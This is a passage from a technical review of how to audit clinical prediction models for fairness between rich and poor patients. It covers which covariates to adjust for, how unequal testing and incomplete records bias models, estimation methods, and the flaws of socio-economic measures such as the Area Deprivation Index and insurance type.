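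Adjusting for illness caused by poverty is allowable when the outcome is care. A man whose damp flat has worsened his asthma needs treatment as much as anyone with equally bad asthma, so comparing equally ill patients is fair to him. When the outcome is health, the same adjustment hides the injustice. Suppose 200 people in Southside and 100 in Northside have the disease, and one in ten of them dies of it in both places. Southside has 20 deaths and Northside has 10, but after adjustment for illness the gap is zero.

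Some cases are harder to judge because illness can also make treatment less suitable. If years of untreated lung disease have left a poor patient too frail for surgery, the surgeon may be right not to operate. Frailty is then an allowable covariate when an audit assesses the surgeon's decisions, but not when it assesses a health service that left the disease untreated. An audit therefore has to specify whose conduct it is assessing.

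Missed appointments caused by shift work are easier to classify. The committee's wording excludes them from the disparity as an access problem, while McGuire's measure includes the lost care. By Jackson's test, a person's work schedule is not a morally appropriate reason to give them less care. A clinic sets its own opening hours, though not its patients' shifts. Weissman and colleagues accept that adjustment may be appropriate when performance depends heavily on community factors beyond a provider's control, but they also suggest adjusting payments to providers while still holding them accountable for equitable performance. A clinic with many shift workers could then receive more money for evening appointments while its results still showed the gap.

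### What an auditor may adjust for

An auditor who applies conditional statistical parity to a clinical prediction model faces the same choice, because the criterion requires deciding which patients count as alike. Suppose a model selects ill patients for a care programme, choosing 50% of those who usually keep appointments and 20% of those who often miss them. In Northside, 90 of the 100 ill people usually keep their appointments, and in Southside 100 of the 200 do.

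The model selects 47% of ill people in Northside and 35% in Southside, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap disappears when an auditor compares only ill people with the same attendance record, because the model treats them identically in both districts. If people miss appointments mainly because of work, the 12-point gap is the better measure of disparity.

The table applies the same reasoning to other variables in an audit of rich and poor patients.

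| Variable | Adjust when comparing who gets care? | Adjust when comparing later health? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of illness | Yes | No, if poverty contributed to it |
| Age | Yes, if it affects need | Usually |
| Refusals | Report results with and without | Report results with and without |
| Missed appointments | No | No |
| Income and insurance | No | No |
| Past spending on care | No, because it also reflects access | No |
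| Hospital or clinic | Only to locate the gap | Only to locate the gap |

Differences in care may arise partly because poorer patients go to worse hospitals. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* cites a study of emergency surgery in which adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the estimated gap between Black and White patients. This suggests that improving particular hospitals could help, but it does not make the gap fair. A hospital that audits a model only on its own patients automatically makes this adjustment because it excludes everyone treated elsewhere.

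Adjusting for severity also relies on the records being equally complete in both districts.

Settling these questions takes more than statistical expertise. Clinicians are best placed to say which variables measure need and when a treatment is unsuitable. The body responsible for the health service should decide, with the patients affected, whether to excuse a gap that arises from refusals, work or insurance. The model's developer should not make that decision, because it could make a gap disappear by adjusting for more variables. Whoever decides should publish the list of allowable covariates, with reasons, before the auditor sees any results. The auditor can then name in advance which of three gaps the audit will treat as the disparity, and report all three: the raw gap, the gap after adjusting for the allowable covariates and the gap after adjusting for everything.

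## What health records can and cannot reveal about need, access and quality

Health records are often more complete for some groups than for others, because a case of disease enters the record only after the person has reached care and somebody there has made the diagnosis. For any group, therefore:

Recorded cases = true cases × share who reach care × share of those whom doctors diagnose

The three terms on the right stand for need, access and quality. The records contain only their product.

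### Three explanations for 80 cases

Suppose clinics in Northside and Southside each record 80 people with the disease. In Northside, 100 people are ill, all of them reach care, and doctors diagnose 80. Southside's figure has at least three possible explanations.

| | True cases | Reach care | Diagnosed, of those who reach care | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 100 | 100% | 80% | 80 |
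| Southside, access failure | 200 | 50% | 80% | 80 |
| Southside, quality failure | 200 | 80% | 50% | 80 |
| Southside, no gap | 100 | 100% | 80% | 80 |

The right response depends on the explanation. An access failure might require evening appointments, while a quality failure might require better testing by the doctors who already see the patients. If there is no gap, Southside needs nothing beyond what Northside needs.

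Counting visits does not show which explanation is correct. Suppose 600 of Southside's 1,000 adults went to a clinic last year. If the explanation is a quality failure, 160 of those patients were ill, compared with 100 under either of the other explanations. The clinics would record 600 patients and 80 diagnoses in every case.

A model trained on these records will estimate an average risk of 8% in both districts, because 8% of adults in each have a diagnosis. An audit that uses the same records will find the average prediction exactly right in both. But if access or quality has failed, the true rate in Southside is 20%. A health service dividing 160 programme places by predicted risk would give 80 to each district, whereas dividing them by need would, in that case, give about 53 to Northside and 107 to Southside. More records of the same kind would not help, because a million adults with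 the same rates would produce the same 8%.

An access failure leaves ill people out of the records, or leaves their records nearly empty. After a quality failure, the records contain patients' symptoms but no diagnosis, so a model trained on those records underestimates how serious the symptoms are.

Chen and colleagues describe several ways people are left out of health records. Undocumented migrants may avoid health care for fear of deportation. In the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider who keeps electronic records. Chen and colleagues also cite a large study of laboratory tests in which facts about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. A model can therefore be accurate partly because it has learned how clinicians treat patients, but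 that is a poor guide to the needs of patients they treat badly.

### Selective testing

Developers often define an outcome by a test result and count everyone without a result as healthy. Some definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never has one cannot count as a case. Developers include untested patients despite this problem because a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else.

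Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. Disparate censorship means that groups have different rates of testing. Undertesting means that people at the same risk have different chances of a test. Southside is undertested relative to Northside if, with r standing for risk:

∫ max(0, P(test ∣ r, Northside) − P(test ∣ r, Southside)) dr > 0

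The formula adds up the shortfalls in Southside residents' chance of a test at each level of risk. There can be a shortfall even when the two districts' testing rates are equal. If doctors test the 300 adults at highest risk in each district, the rates are identical, but a Southside resident has to be at higher risk to get a test because more people there are ill.

Chang and colleagues simulated how unequal testing affects a model. Each simulated patient had ten characteristics that determined a risk score, and everyone who scored at least 5 had the disease. In one group, doctors tested everyone who scored 5 or more. In the other, the threshold for testing rose in steps from 5 to 7, and patients below it had only a small chance of a test. When the group with more disease had the higher threshold, the difference in AUROC between the groups grew as the threshold rose, but when the group with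 less disease had it, the difference never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. The group with more disease contains most of the ill patients, so failing to test them removes most of the cases a model could learn from.

This result is worrying for deprived districts, which tend to have more disease and probably get fewer tests for the same risk. The small difference in the opposite case is only partly reassuring, because AUROC doesn't measure whether a group's predicted risks are all too low.

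A gap can also open when the same symptoms mean different things in different groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. In the simulations, the gap widened as the symptoms that prompted a test diverged from those that indicated disease.

Testing rates differ between patient groups in real hospital data, but it is harder to show that the differences are unjustified. Chang and colleagues examined 417,923 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to have several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The comparison did not hold risk constant, so it establishes that testing rates differed (disparate censorship) but not that Black patients were tested too little. It also covered race rather than socio-economic group, though the same comparison by income or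 area deprivation would be simple wherever hospitals record them.

### Reading an audit's results for each group

Most audits compare a model's performance between groups and treat a difference as a warning. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons can mislead even when the records are complete. Suppose a model is right for 90% of low-risk patients and 70% of high-risk patients in both the Northside and Southside districts. If 20% of Northside's patients and 50% of Southside's are high-risk, the model's accuracy is 86% in Northside and 80% in Southside, although it works equally well in both for patients with the same level of risk.

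To detect this, the auditor can reweight the whole population to match Southside's mix of patients and compare the resulting accuracy with Southside's actual accuracy. Here both are 80%, so the mix explains the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a bad model can pass this check. If a model handles high-risk patients poorly everywhere, the mix will explain Southside's lower accuracy, even though a better model might have removed the gap.

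When some people are missing from the data, the comparison may be invalid, depending on why they are missing. The table assumes the best possible model for the available data, with each patient's group among its inputs.

| Entry into the data depends on | What happens when the model is used on the whole population |
|---|---|
| Only the model's inputs | It is calibrated in every group |
| Only whether the person is ill | Its risks are wrong, but a given score means the same in every group |
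| Illness together with group or other inputs | A given score may mean different things in different groups |

An access failure like Southside's belongs in the last row, because it keeps ill people out of the data more often in one district than in the other. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, ill people had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and 25% in the other, while healthy people had an 80% chance in both. At those rates, patients with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. A model could match both figures, and an audit using the same data would not detect that they were too low.

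The theory is sound, but the experiments used simulated data and Californian census records, so they do not show how large these errors are in health care. The results still show that auditors need to know how patients entered a dataset before they interpret a gap, or the absence of one. Few fairness metrics avoid this problem. Of the 63 that Matos and colleagues catalogued, 48 rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. The other 15 do not use outcomes, so they cannot show whether a difference in predictions matches a difference in need.

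### Estimating the results of missing tests

Several methods estimate what the records leave out. Chang and Wiens (2024, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*) train a model on tested patients and use it to give each untested patient a provisional probability of disease, rather than assuming they don't have it. They also estimate how likely each patient was to be tested. They then retrain the model on all patients, lowering the estimates most for untested patients whom doctors would usually have tested, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle.

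In one set of simulations, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and the group with twice as much disease was half as likely to be tested. The new method's median AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for the usual practice of treating untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients gave a slightly higher median, 0.815, but was less dependable, with a lowest AUROC of 0.623 across the simulations, compared with 0.768 for the new method.

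Chang and Wiens also used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers could treat the recorded outcomes as true and then hide some of them according to invented testing policies. With one set of policies, the method's median AUROC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the true outcomes. The method recovered most of the lost information, though neither AUROC is high enough for a useful sepsis model. The researchers invented the testing bias in both experiments, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the method would work with real doctors' testing decisions.

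The method provides no information about the kinds of patients doctors never test. It also assumes that the recorded characteristics include everything that affects both illness and testing. This assumption fails when a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that observation.

### Adding a known prevalence

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for what the doctor notices but does not record. Their model has two parts:

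Risk score: r = X·β + Z

Chance of a test = σ(α·r + X·δ)

X stands for the patient's recorded characteristics and Z for the unrecorded ones. β measures how much each recorded characteristic contributes to risk, and α measures how strongly testing depends on risk. δ captures influences on testing other than risk, such as an age limit for screening or a barrier that poor patients face. The function σ turns a score into a probability.

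The data alone fit many versions of this model, including one in which no untested patients are ill and one in which all of them are. Balachandar and colleagues narrow the range by fixing the overall prevalence of the disease at a figure from outside the data and by assuming that at least one characteristic affects testing only through risk. For example, a patient's height might affect the risk of cancer but shouldn't otherwise affect who gets a test.

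One study tested a model on data from 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. The study constrained the model by setting the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. With this constraint, estimated risk rose with age throughout. Without it, estimated risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts earlier research.

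Some untested women attended a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's risk estimates. Among them, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest estimated risk were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. This is good evidence that the model can rank untested women by risk, at least those who return for a visit. The evidence about unequal testing is much weaker. The estimates suggested that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but there were too few of these women to rule out no difference.

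The outside figure must be accurate. Balachandar and colleagues took theirs from published cancer incidence, which counts only diagnosed cancers, so the same approach would underestimate a disease that often goes undiagnosed. Overall prevalence is also not enough to work out the prevalence in each group. If 300 of the 2,000 adults in the two districts are ill, the number in Southside is still unknown. Even a separate figure of 200 for Southside would only rule out the "no gap" explanation. It would show that doctors had diagnosed 40% of the district's ill people, but this could be because 50% saw a doctor and 80% of those were diagnosed, or because 80% saw a doctor and only 50% of those were diagnosed.

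### Comparing groups when many cases go unrecorded

If nobody knows the prevalence, it may still be possible to estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, do this with positive-unlabelled learning, which treats recorded cases as true and everyone else as unknown. They make three assumptions:

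- every recorded case is real;
- within a group, every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis;
- people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

The chance of a recorded diagnosis is therefore the chance of illness given the symptoms, multiplied by the group's diagnosis rate. The data can't determine the size of either factor, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same product. But any resulting error in scale is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when the analyst divides one group's prevalence by the other's.

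For example, suppose everyone with the disease has a certain symptom, and half the people with that symptom have the disease. Northside then has 200 people with the symptom. The table shows the results of applying the method to each explanation of Southside's 80 cases. These results assume that people with the symptom are equally likely to attend a clinic whether or not they have the disease.

| | People with the symptom | Of these, seen at a clinic | Diagnosed | Estimated illness relative to Northside | True illness relative to Northside |
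|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southside, access failure | 400 | 200 | 80 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Southside, quality failure | 400 | 320 | 80 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Southside, no gap | 200 | 200 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The method detects the quality failure because Southside's doctors diagnose 25% of the patients they see with the symptom, while Northside's diagnose 40%. It cannot detect the access failure because people who never attend have no recorded symptoms.

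Shanmugam and Pierson applied the method to partner violence, which health services diagnose in only about a quarter of true cases. Among people admitted to hospital from an emergency department, they estimated higher rates for unmarried patients and racial minorities. A figure caption also reports a higher rate for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, but the main text gives this result for Medicare. If Medicaid is correct, as seems likely, this is one of the few socio-economic results from any of these methods.

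The second assumption is doubtful for many conditions, because doctors are more likely to recognise severe cases. The third can also fail, but if the same symptoms signal illness more often in the group where the condition is more common, the method underestimates the gap, and an analyst can still report the result as a minimum. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether the model's predicted diagnosis rates match the recorded ones in each group. A mismatch is a reason to distrust the assumptions, though they can be wrong even when the rates match.

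### Following severity over time

For a long-term disease, repeated measurements provide information that a single diagnosis cannot. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, separate three ways in which a group can be worse off: its patients may be sicker at their first visit, decline faster while in care, or come back less often when equally ill. The model treats severity as a hidden quantity that changes steadily:

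Severity at time t = severity at first visit + rate of decline × t

log(visit rate) = β₀ + β₁ × severity + group effect

Test results depend on severity plus random noise. Groups can differ in their average severity at the first visit, their average rate of decline and how group membership affects their visits.

Ignoring these differences biases the estimates against underserved patients. In simulations, a model that ignored differences at the first visit underestimated the underserved group's severity by an average of 0.89 standard deviations and overestimated the other group's by 1.02. The standard deviation is that of first-visit severity in a reference group. The full model's average errors were no larger than 0.02.

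Chiang and colleagues studied 2,942 heart failure patients at a New York hospital system. They estimated that Black patients started care 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. Black patients also made 10% fewer visits than White patients at the same severity. When their model accounted for such differences, it ranked more visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter.

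All this depends on equally severe illness producing the same test results, on average, in every group. If equally severe heart failure raised a blood marker more in one group than in another, an analyst could not tell from the data whether that group was sicker or just had higher readings at the same severity. The analyst would need outside evidence, such as a study that measured severity another way.

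The model also includes only people who eventually have a first visit, so it misses anyone who dies before one. A first visit may be late because the patient could not reach a clinic, or because a family doctor saw them several times and missed the signs, and the timing alone does not show which. The study compared racial and ethnic groups, but the same model could compare patients by income or neighbourhood.

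### Measuring illness outside the records

The most direct solution is to test for the disease in people whom clinics may not have seen. Suppose researchers test a random sample of 200 Southside adults, ask each about recent clinic visits and check their records. The results would differ under each of the three explanations.

| | Ill in the sample | Of these, have been to a clinic | Of these, have a diagnosis |
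|---|---|---|---|
| Access failure | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Quality failure | 40 | 32 | 16 |
| No gap | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Testing alone would show whether there was "no gap" or one of the two failures, and the question about visits would show which failure it was. The sample is barely large enough for this and too small to audit a model closely. If the model flagged 20 of the 40 ill people, its true sensitivity in Southside could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

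Random testing requires a test that doesn't depend on a doctor's judgement, such as a blood marker. For conditions without one, researchers have to ask people, and their answers may be incomplete too. *Can men's violence reporting behavior be improved?*, a trial in Tanzania, describes women's own reports of violence by a partner as more reliable than police or hospital records, but adds that some women stay silent for fear of retaliation. In a 2010 survey of 10,009 women in Burkina Faso, cited in *Nothing but the truth*, only 0.78% reported ever experiencing severe physical violence, which is almost certainly too low. If poorer women risk more by reporting violence, a survey will understate the gap in violence between rich and poor women.

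People who avoid clinics may also avoid researchers. Suppose access has failed in Southside, and the 20 ill people in the sample who have never been to a clinic refuse to take part. The researchers will find only 20 ill people, all of whom have been to a clinic and 16 of whom have a diagnosis. They would expect the same result if there were no gap. The researchers should therefore spend much of their budget on home visits and repeated invitations, and publish the refusal rate for each district alongside the results.

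## How socio-economic groups are defined and measured

Socio-economic position includes education, income and wealth, and a person can rank high on one and low on another. A retired teacher, for example, may have a degree and a valuable house but a small pension. Health records rarely contain these facts, so researchers who audit clinical prediction models mostly use what the records do contain, such as a patient's address or, in the United States, type of insurance.

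### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How often health records hold it | Whom it misclassifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Money coming in | Rarely | Retired people with savings, people with irregular earnings |
| Wealth | Savings and property, minus debts | Almost never | People with a valuable home but little money to spend |
| Education | Schooling, and the jobs and knowledge it leads to | Sometimes | Older people, who grew up when few stayed on at school |
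| Occupation | Pay, status and working conditions | Sometimes, often out of date | Retired people, unpaid carers |
| Insurance type | In the US, whether someone qualifies for Medicaid | Almost always in the US | Poor people who don't qualify or never enrolled, and older people, whom Medicare covers at any income |
| HOUSES | Size and value of the person's home | Not held, but a US address is enough to look it up | A poor widow in a large house, people with no fixed address |
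| Area index | Conditions in the neighbourhood | Not held, but an address is enough to look it up | Poor people in rich areas, rich people in poor areas |

The best measure of socio-economic position depends on the question. Income matters most for whether a patient can afford a prescription, education for whether they can follow a complicated letter, and occupation for whether they can attend a daytime appointment.

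HOUSES is a score for an individual home. *Beyond biological risk* describes how it combines the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the floor area and the estimated building value, all from county property records. The score compares each home with others in the same county, so someone in the lowest quarter of a wealthy county may be better off than the average resident of a poor one.

An area index gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same score. According to *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*, the US Area Deprivation Index combines 17 census items on income, education, employment and housing, for areas of 600 to 3,000 people. The English Index of Multiple Deprivation covers areas of about 1,500 people and combines income, employment, education, health, crime, access to housing and services, and the living environment. Because the English index includes health,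 an analyst who uses all of it to study health is partly comparing health with itself. Using only the income part avoids this. The simpler Townsend score uses the shares of people who are unemployed and of households that are overcrowded, have no car or don't own their home. It can miss rural poverty, because poor households there often have to own a car.

Area indices are popular because almost every patient has an address. Ghazalbash and colleagues discarded fewer than 0.3% of their Ontario records for missing data, mostly missing area-index values. Some audits use much larger areas. *Looking Beyond What You See* (2024), a chest X-ray study, grouped patients by their county's income and insurance coverage, and a US county can have more than a million residents.

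### Poor people outside poor areas

Suppose a model finds 80% of ill people who are not poor but only 60% of those who are. In Southside, 40% of ill people are poor, and in Northside 10% are. The model's sensitivity in each district is then:

Southside: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% = 72%

Northside: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 80% = 78%

The true gap between poor and other patients is 20 percentage points, but the gap between the districts is only 6 points, or 30% of it. In general:

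Gap between areas = gap between poor and other people × (share poor in the deprived area − share poor elsewhere)

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients. The gap appears smaller when patients are grouped by district than by personal income, so an audit by district would need about 11 times as many patients. If a district audit finds no difference, that is weak evidence that the model serves rich and poor patients equally well.

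The formula assumes that the district itself has no effect. If poor equipment in Southside's clinics lowered the model's sensitivity by 20 points for everyone there, the gap between the districts would be 26 points, larger than the gap between poor and other patients within either district.

Area measures can also miss many poor people. Suppose a fifth of the population lives in areas classed as deprived, and 40% of people in those areas are poor, compared with 10% elsewhere. Then 8% of the population is poor and lives in a deprived area, and another 8% is poor and lives elsewhere. Comparing the most deprived fifth of areas with the rest, as Ghazalbash and colleagues did, would put half of the poor people in the better-off group.

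Real measures can disagree even more. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) classified 3,041 older residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, by both HOUSES and the Area Deprivation Index. Of the 652 people in the lowest quarter by HOUSES, only 78 (12%) also counted as deprived by the area index's national ranking, and 261 (40%) by its ranking within the state. HOUSES also has errors, so the area index does not account for the whole mismatch.

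### House prices in the US Area Deprivation Index

Errors in an area index matter more when payments depend on the index. In 2023, one of Medicare's payment programmes began giving larger advance payments to groups of health-care providers with more patients who had low incomes or lived in areas at or above the 85th percentile of the Area Deprivation Index. But critics found that almost no neighbourhoods in New York City, and none in Washington, DC, met that cut-off.

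Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, traced the problem to a failure to standardise the data. An index that adds percentages to dollar amounts must first standardise them by converting each figure into the number of standard deviations it lies from the average. The Neighborhood Atlas, the University of Wisconsin project that publishes the most widely used version of the index, multiplies the raw figures by their weights instead. Petterson calculated the score of an area at the 85th percentile of deprivation on every item.

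| Item | Value | Weight | Contribution from raw figures | Contribution after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | −0.0688 | −6,660 | 0.05 |
| Median income | $36,854 | −0.0977 | −3,601 | 0.09 |
| Share below the poverty line | 21% | 0.0977 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| All 17 items | | | −10,390 | 1.10 |

Home value and income make up 98.8% of the raw score, while poverty, unemployment and schooling contribute almost nothing. When Petterson left the figures unstandardised, the resulting ranks had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published ones, compared with only 0.72 when the figures were standardised. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* says that poverty, income and education have the most weight, which is true of the listed weights but not of the published scores.

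Poor tenants in an expensive city appear well off when measured by the median home value in their area, because the homes around them cost a lot. This measure is also unreliable where few people own their homes. In the tenth of areas with the lowest home ownership, its average margin of error was about $105,000.

The index's publishers responded to earlier criticism by citing nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles. Those articles don't show that the index measures the 17 things it lists. They may show that it predicts health, but house prices would probably do that too.

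In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) built a corrected version of the Area Deprivation Index and compared it with the original in 235,952 areas. The two versions differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26.2% of areas. The original tended to understate deprivation in cities, especially in New York State. Where the versions disagreed most, the corrected one was more closely related to life expectancy. The researchers also updated the weights and several of the items, so standardising does not explain all the differences. The original was still uncorrected when they published in January 2026.

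An equity audit that uses the original index in an expensive city may put poor tenants in the less deprived group and so underestimate the gap between groups.

### Insurance type in chest X-ray studies

Few audits compare socio-economic groups, and the best-known ones use insurance. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three collections of X-rays, one of which recorded insurance. That collection contained 371,858 images from 65,079 patients at a Boston hospital, and about 9% of it came from Medicaid patients. The models wrongly labelled ill patients as healthy more often when the patients had Medicaid, which the researchers used as an imperfect marker of low income. They left Medicare patients out of this comparison because most of them are old.

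In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the groups also differed in age and in how much disease they had. A single decision threshold can then produce different error rates even if the model reads every group's images equally well. In one of the other collections, 9% of Black women over 40 had an X-ray with no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so any bias in the reports would affect both the training and the test data. They argued that the experiment could not separate a biased model from biased data, not that the models were fair.

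There were already signs that insurance and age were hard to separate. The model in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) could partly predict from an X-ray whether a patient had Medicaid, with an AUROC of 0.70. It focused on bone edges and joints, which suggests it was detecting age.

A much larger test supports this suspicion. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance across 117 models. Only two of its six chest X-ray datasets recorded insurance. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant gap between the insurance groups.

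| Measure | Comparing patients within each hospital | Comparing patients of similar age within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 59 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| False positive rate | 116 of 117 | 18 of 117 |

Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group, but 28% in the Medicaid group and 32% in the private insurance group. Most of the apparent gap between insurance groups was therefore probably due to age.

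The models may still perform differently for rich and poor patients, because with age held fixed, a typical test could detect only AUROC gaps larger than about 0.11. This finding also does not directly overturn the 2021 result, which left out Medicare patients and concerned missed disease rather than false alarms. Comparing only Medicaid with private insurance would better test the effect of income, because those two groups have similar shares of older patients.

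### Housing and neighbourhood in asthma and dementia models

Studies that use housing-based scores come closer to measuring a patient's own circumstances, but they have been small. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, cites a 2022 study at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota that tested two models for predicting whether a child with asthma will have an attack within a year. The study compared children in the lowest quarter of HOUSES, a housing-based score, with the rest. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the share of cases missed, was 1.35 times as high for the poorer children with one model and 1.25 times as high with the other.

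Incomplete records may explain part of the difference. In the training data, the severity of a child's asthma was missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others. But the test included only 15 poorer children, 8 of whom had an attack. The first model predicted 3 of those 8 attacks, a sensitivity of 38% (interval 14% to 69%), and 17 of the 29 attacks among the other children, or 59% (interval 41% to 74%). If it had predicted two more of the poorer children's attacks, its sensitivity would have been higher for them than for the others. The review says that the models performed significantly worse for poorer children, but these numbers are too small to support that.

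The Area Deprivation Index was even less useful in that study. It classed only six children in the test data as deprived, and none of them had an attack, so sensitivity could not be calculated for this group. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, another small study with data on 303 patients, found that a model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was more accurate for patients of high socio-economic status, but found no clear gap for asthma.

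In a larger study, Liu and colleagues trained four types of model on five years of health records to predict who would develop dementia in the following year. In the group of 3,041 people, a committee made the diagnoses from detailed assessments of randomly chosen residents, so selective testing is less of a concern than in most studies. The table shows the balanced error rates of one model, a random forest.

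| Measure | Share of people classed as low | Error rate, others | Error rate, low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOUSES | 21% | 29.4% (25% to 34%) | 31.8% (24% to 39%) |
| Area index, state ranking | 25% | 27.8% (24% to 32%) | 36.3% (29% to 44%) |
| Area index, national ranking | 4% | 30.1% (26% to 34%) | 32.6% (18% to 49%) |

The model appears to work less well for poorer people on all three measures, but the gap is more than three times as large with the state ranking as with the other two. The study reports all three gaps as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with such wide intervals. In a second group of 19,572 people, for whom HOUSES was not available, the random forest's gap was less than 2 points with either ranking. One of the other models did better for the deprived group with the state ranking.

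Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by adding artificial records of low-status patients to the training data. In the larger group, doing this with the state ranking cut a logistic regression model's gap from 4.5% of the better-off group's error rate to 0.2%. But the same model's gap measured by the national ranking grew from 5.6% to 9.3%. A developer who closes a gap on one measure should therefore check the others before claiming that the model is fairer to poor patients.

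### Where to draw the line

Health usually improves steadily from the poorest people to the richest, without a sharp break at a poverty line. Any division into two groups is therefore partly arbitrary, and where the line is drawn can change the result. Suppose a model's sensitivity varies by income as follows, with equal numbers of ill people in each income fifth.

| Income fifth | Poorest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest |
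|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

The gap is 26 points between the poorest and richest fifths, 22.5 between the poorest fifth and everyone else, 15 between the poorest two fifths and the other three, and 10 between the richest fifth and everyone else. A developer who chose the cut-point after seeing the results could more than halve the reported gap.

Reporting all five figures avoids the problem. An auditor who needs a single number can use the slope index of inequality, which uses everyone's data. It is the difference between the two ends of a straight line fitted through the results, with people ranked from poorest to richest. In this example the index is 29 points, but it does not show that most of the difference lies between the poorest fifth and the next.

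A cut-off can also be too extreme for the place where researchers use it. In the dementia study, 4% of people were classed as deprived under the national cut-off and 25% under the state cut-off, although both were based on the same index.

### Small groups and wide intervals

A model may fail poor Black women while performing acceptably for poor people, Black people and women overall. Checking for this requires dividing patients by several characteristics at once, which can produce very small groups. If a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 10% have Medicaid, 20% are Black and half are women, it would contain 100 Black women with Medicaid, assuming these characteristics are unrelated. If 10% of those women had the disease, the group would include only 10 patients with it.

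If the model finds 8 of the 10 ill women in the smaller group, its sensitivity for that group is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 94%. The same sensitivity across all 1,000 ill patients in the test set would have an interval of 77% to 82%. Estimating the smaller group's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 ill women, and therefore a test set of about 250,000 patients.

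Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups of 15 or fewer, which avoids publishing meaningless figures but leaves some patients unexamined. An auditor could instead combine data from several hospitals or recruit more people from the smallest groups.

Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served is also difficult because some gap will appear by chance even if the model works equally well for everyone. In the Boston data, Lotfinia and colleagues found a median AUROC gap of 0.060 between racial groups and calculated that chance alone would produce a gap of 0.046. The same would happen with income groups. Treating several X-rays of one patient as if they came from different people makes chance gaps look less likely than they are. When the researchers counted patients instead of images, the gap in false positive rates expected by chance was typically about twice as large.

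### Why measures don't transfer between countries

Medicaid identifies many poor people in the United States because eligibility depends partly on income. States set different limits, so a worker who qualifies in one state may not qualify in another. England has no equivalent, since the National Health Service covers residents whatever their income. In South Korea, *The relationship between childhood asthma and socioeconomic status* divided families into five groups by their national health insurance premiums, with those on medical aid at the bottom. Insurance there ranks the whole population, which the US categories do not. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where health insurance works differently.

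Area indices are also hard to compare between countries, because most rank places only against others in the same country. An area in the most deprived tenth of England is not necessarily as poor as one in the most deprived tenth of the United States. The items in an index can also mean different things in different places. Having no car is a sign of poverty in much of the United States but may be a matter of convenience in central London.

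Researchers can sometimes use one country's formula in another if they recalculate it with local data. Gladish and colleagues recalculated a French deprivation index with US census figures, and the result agreed better with their corrected index than with the original. If hospitals in several countries use the same model, an auditor could rank patients by the best local measure and compare the same fifths in each country. This would show whether the model works less well for relatively poor patients in each country, but not whether it works equally well for people with the same standard of living in different countries.

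## When a patient's circumstances may change a prediction or recommendation

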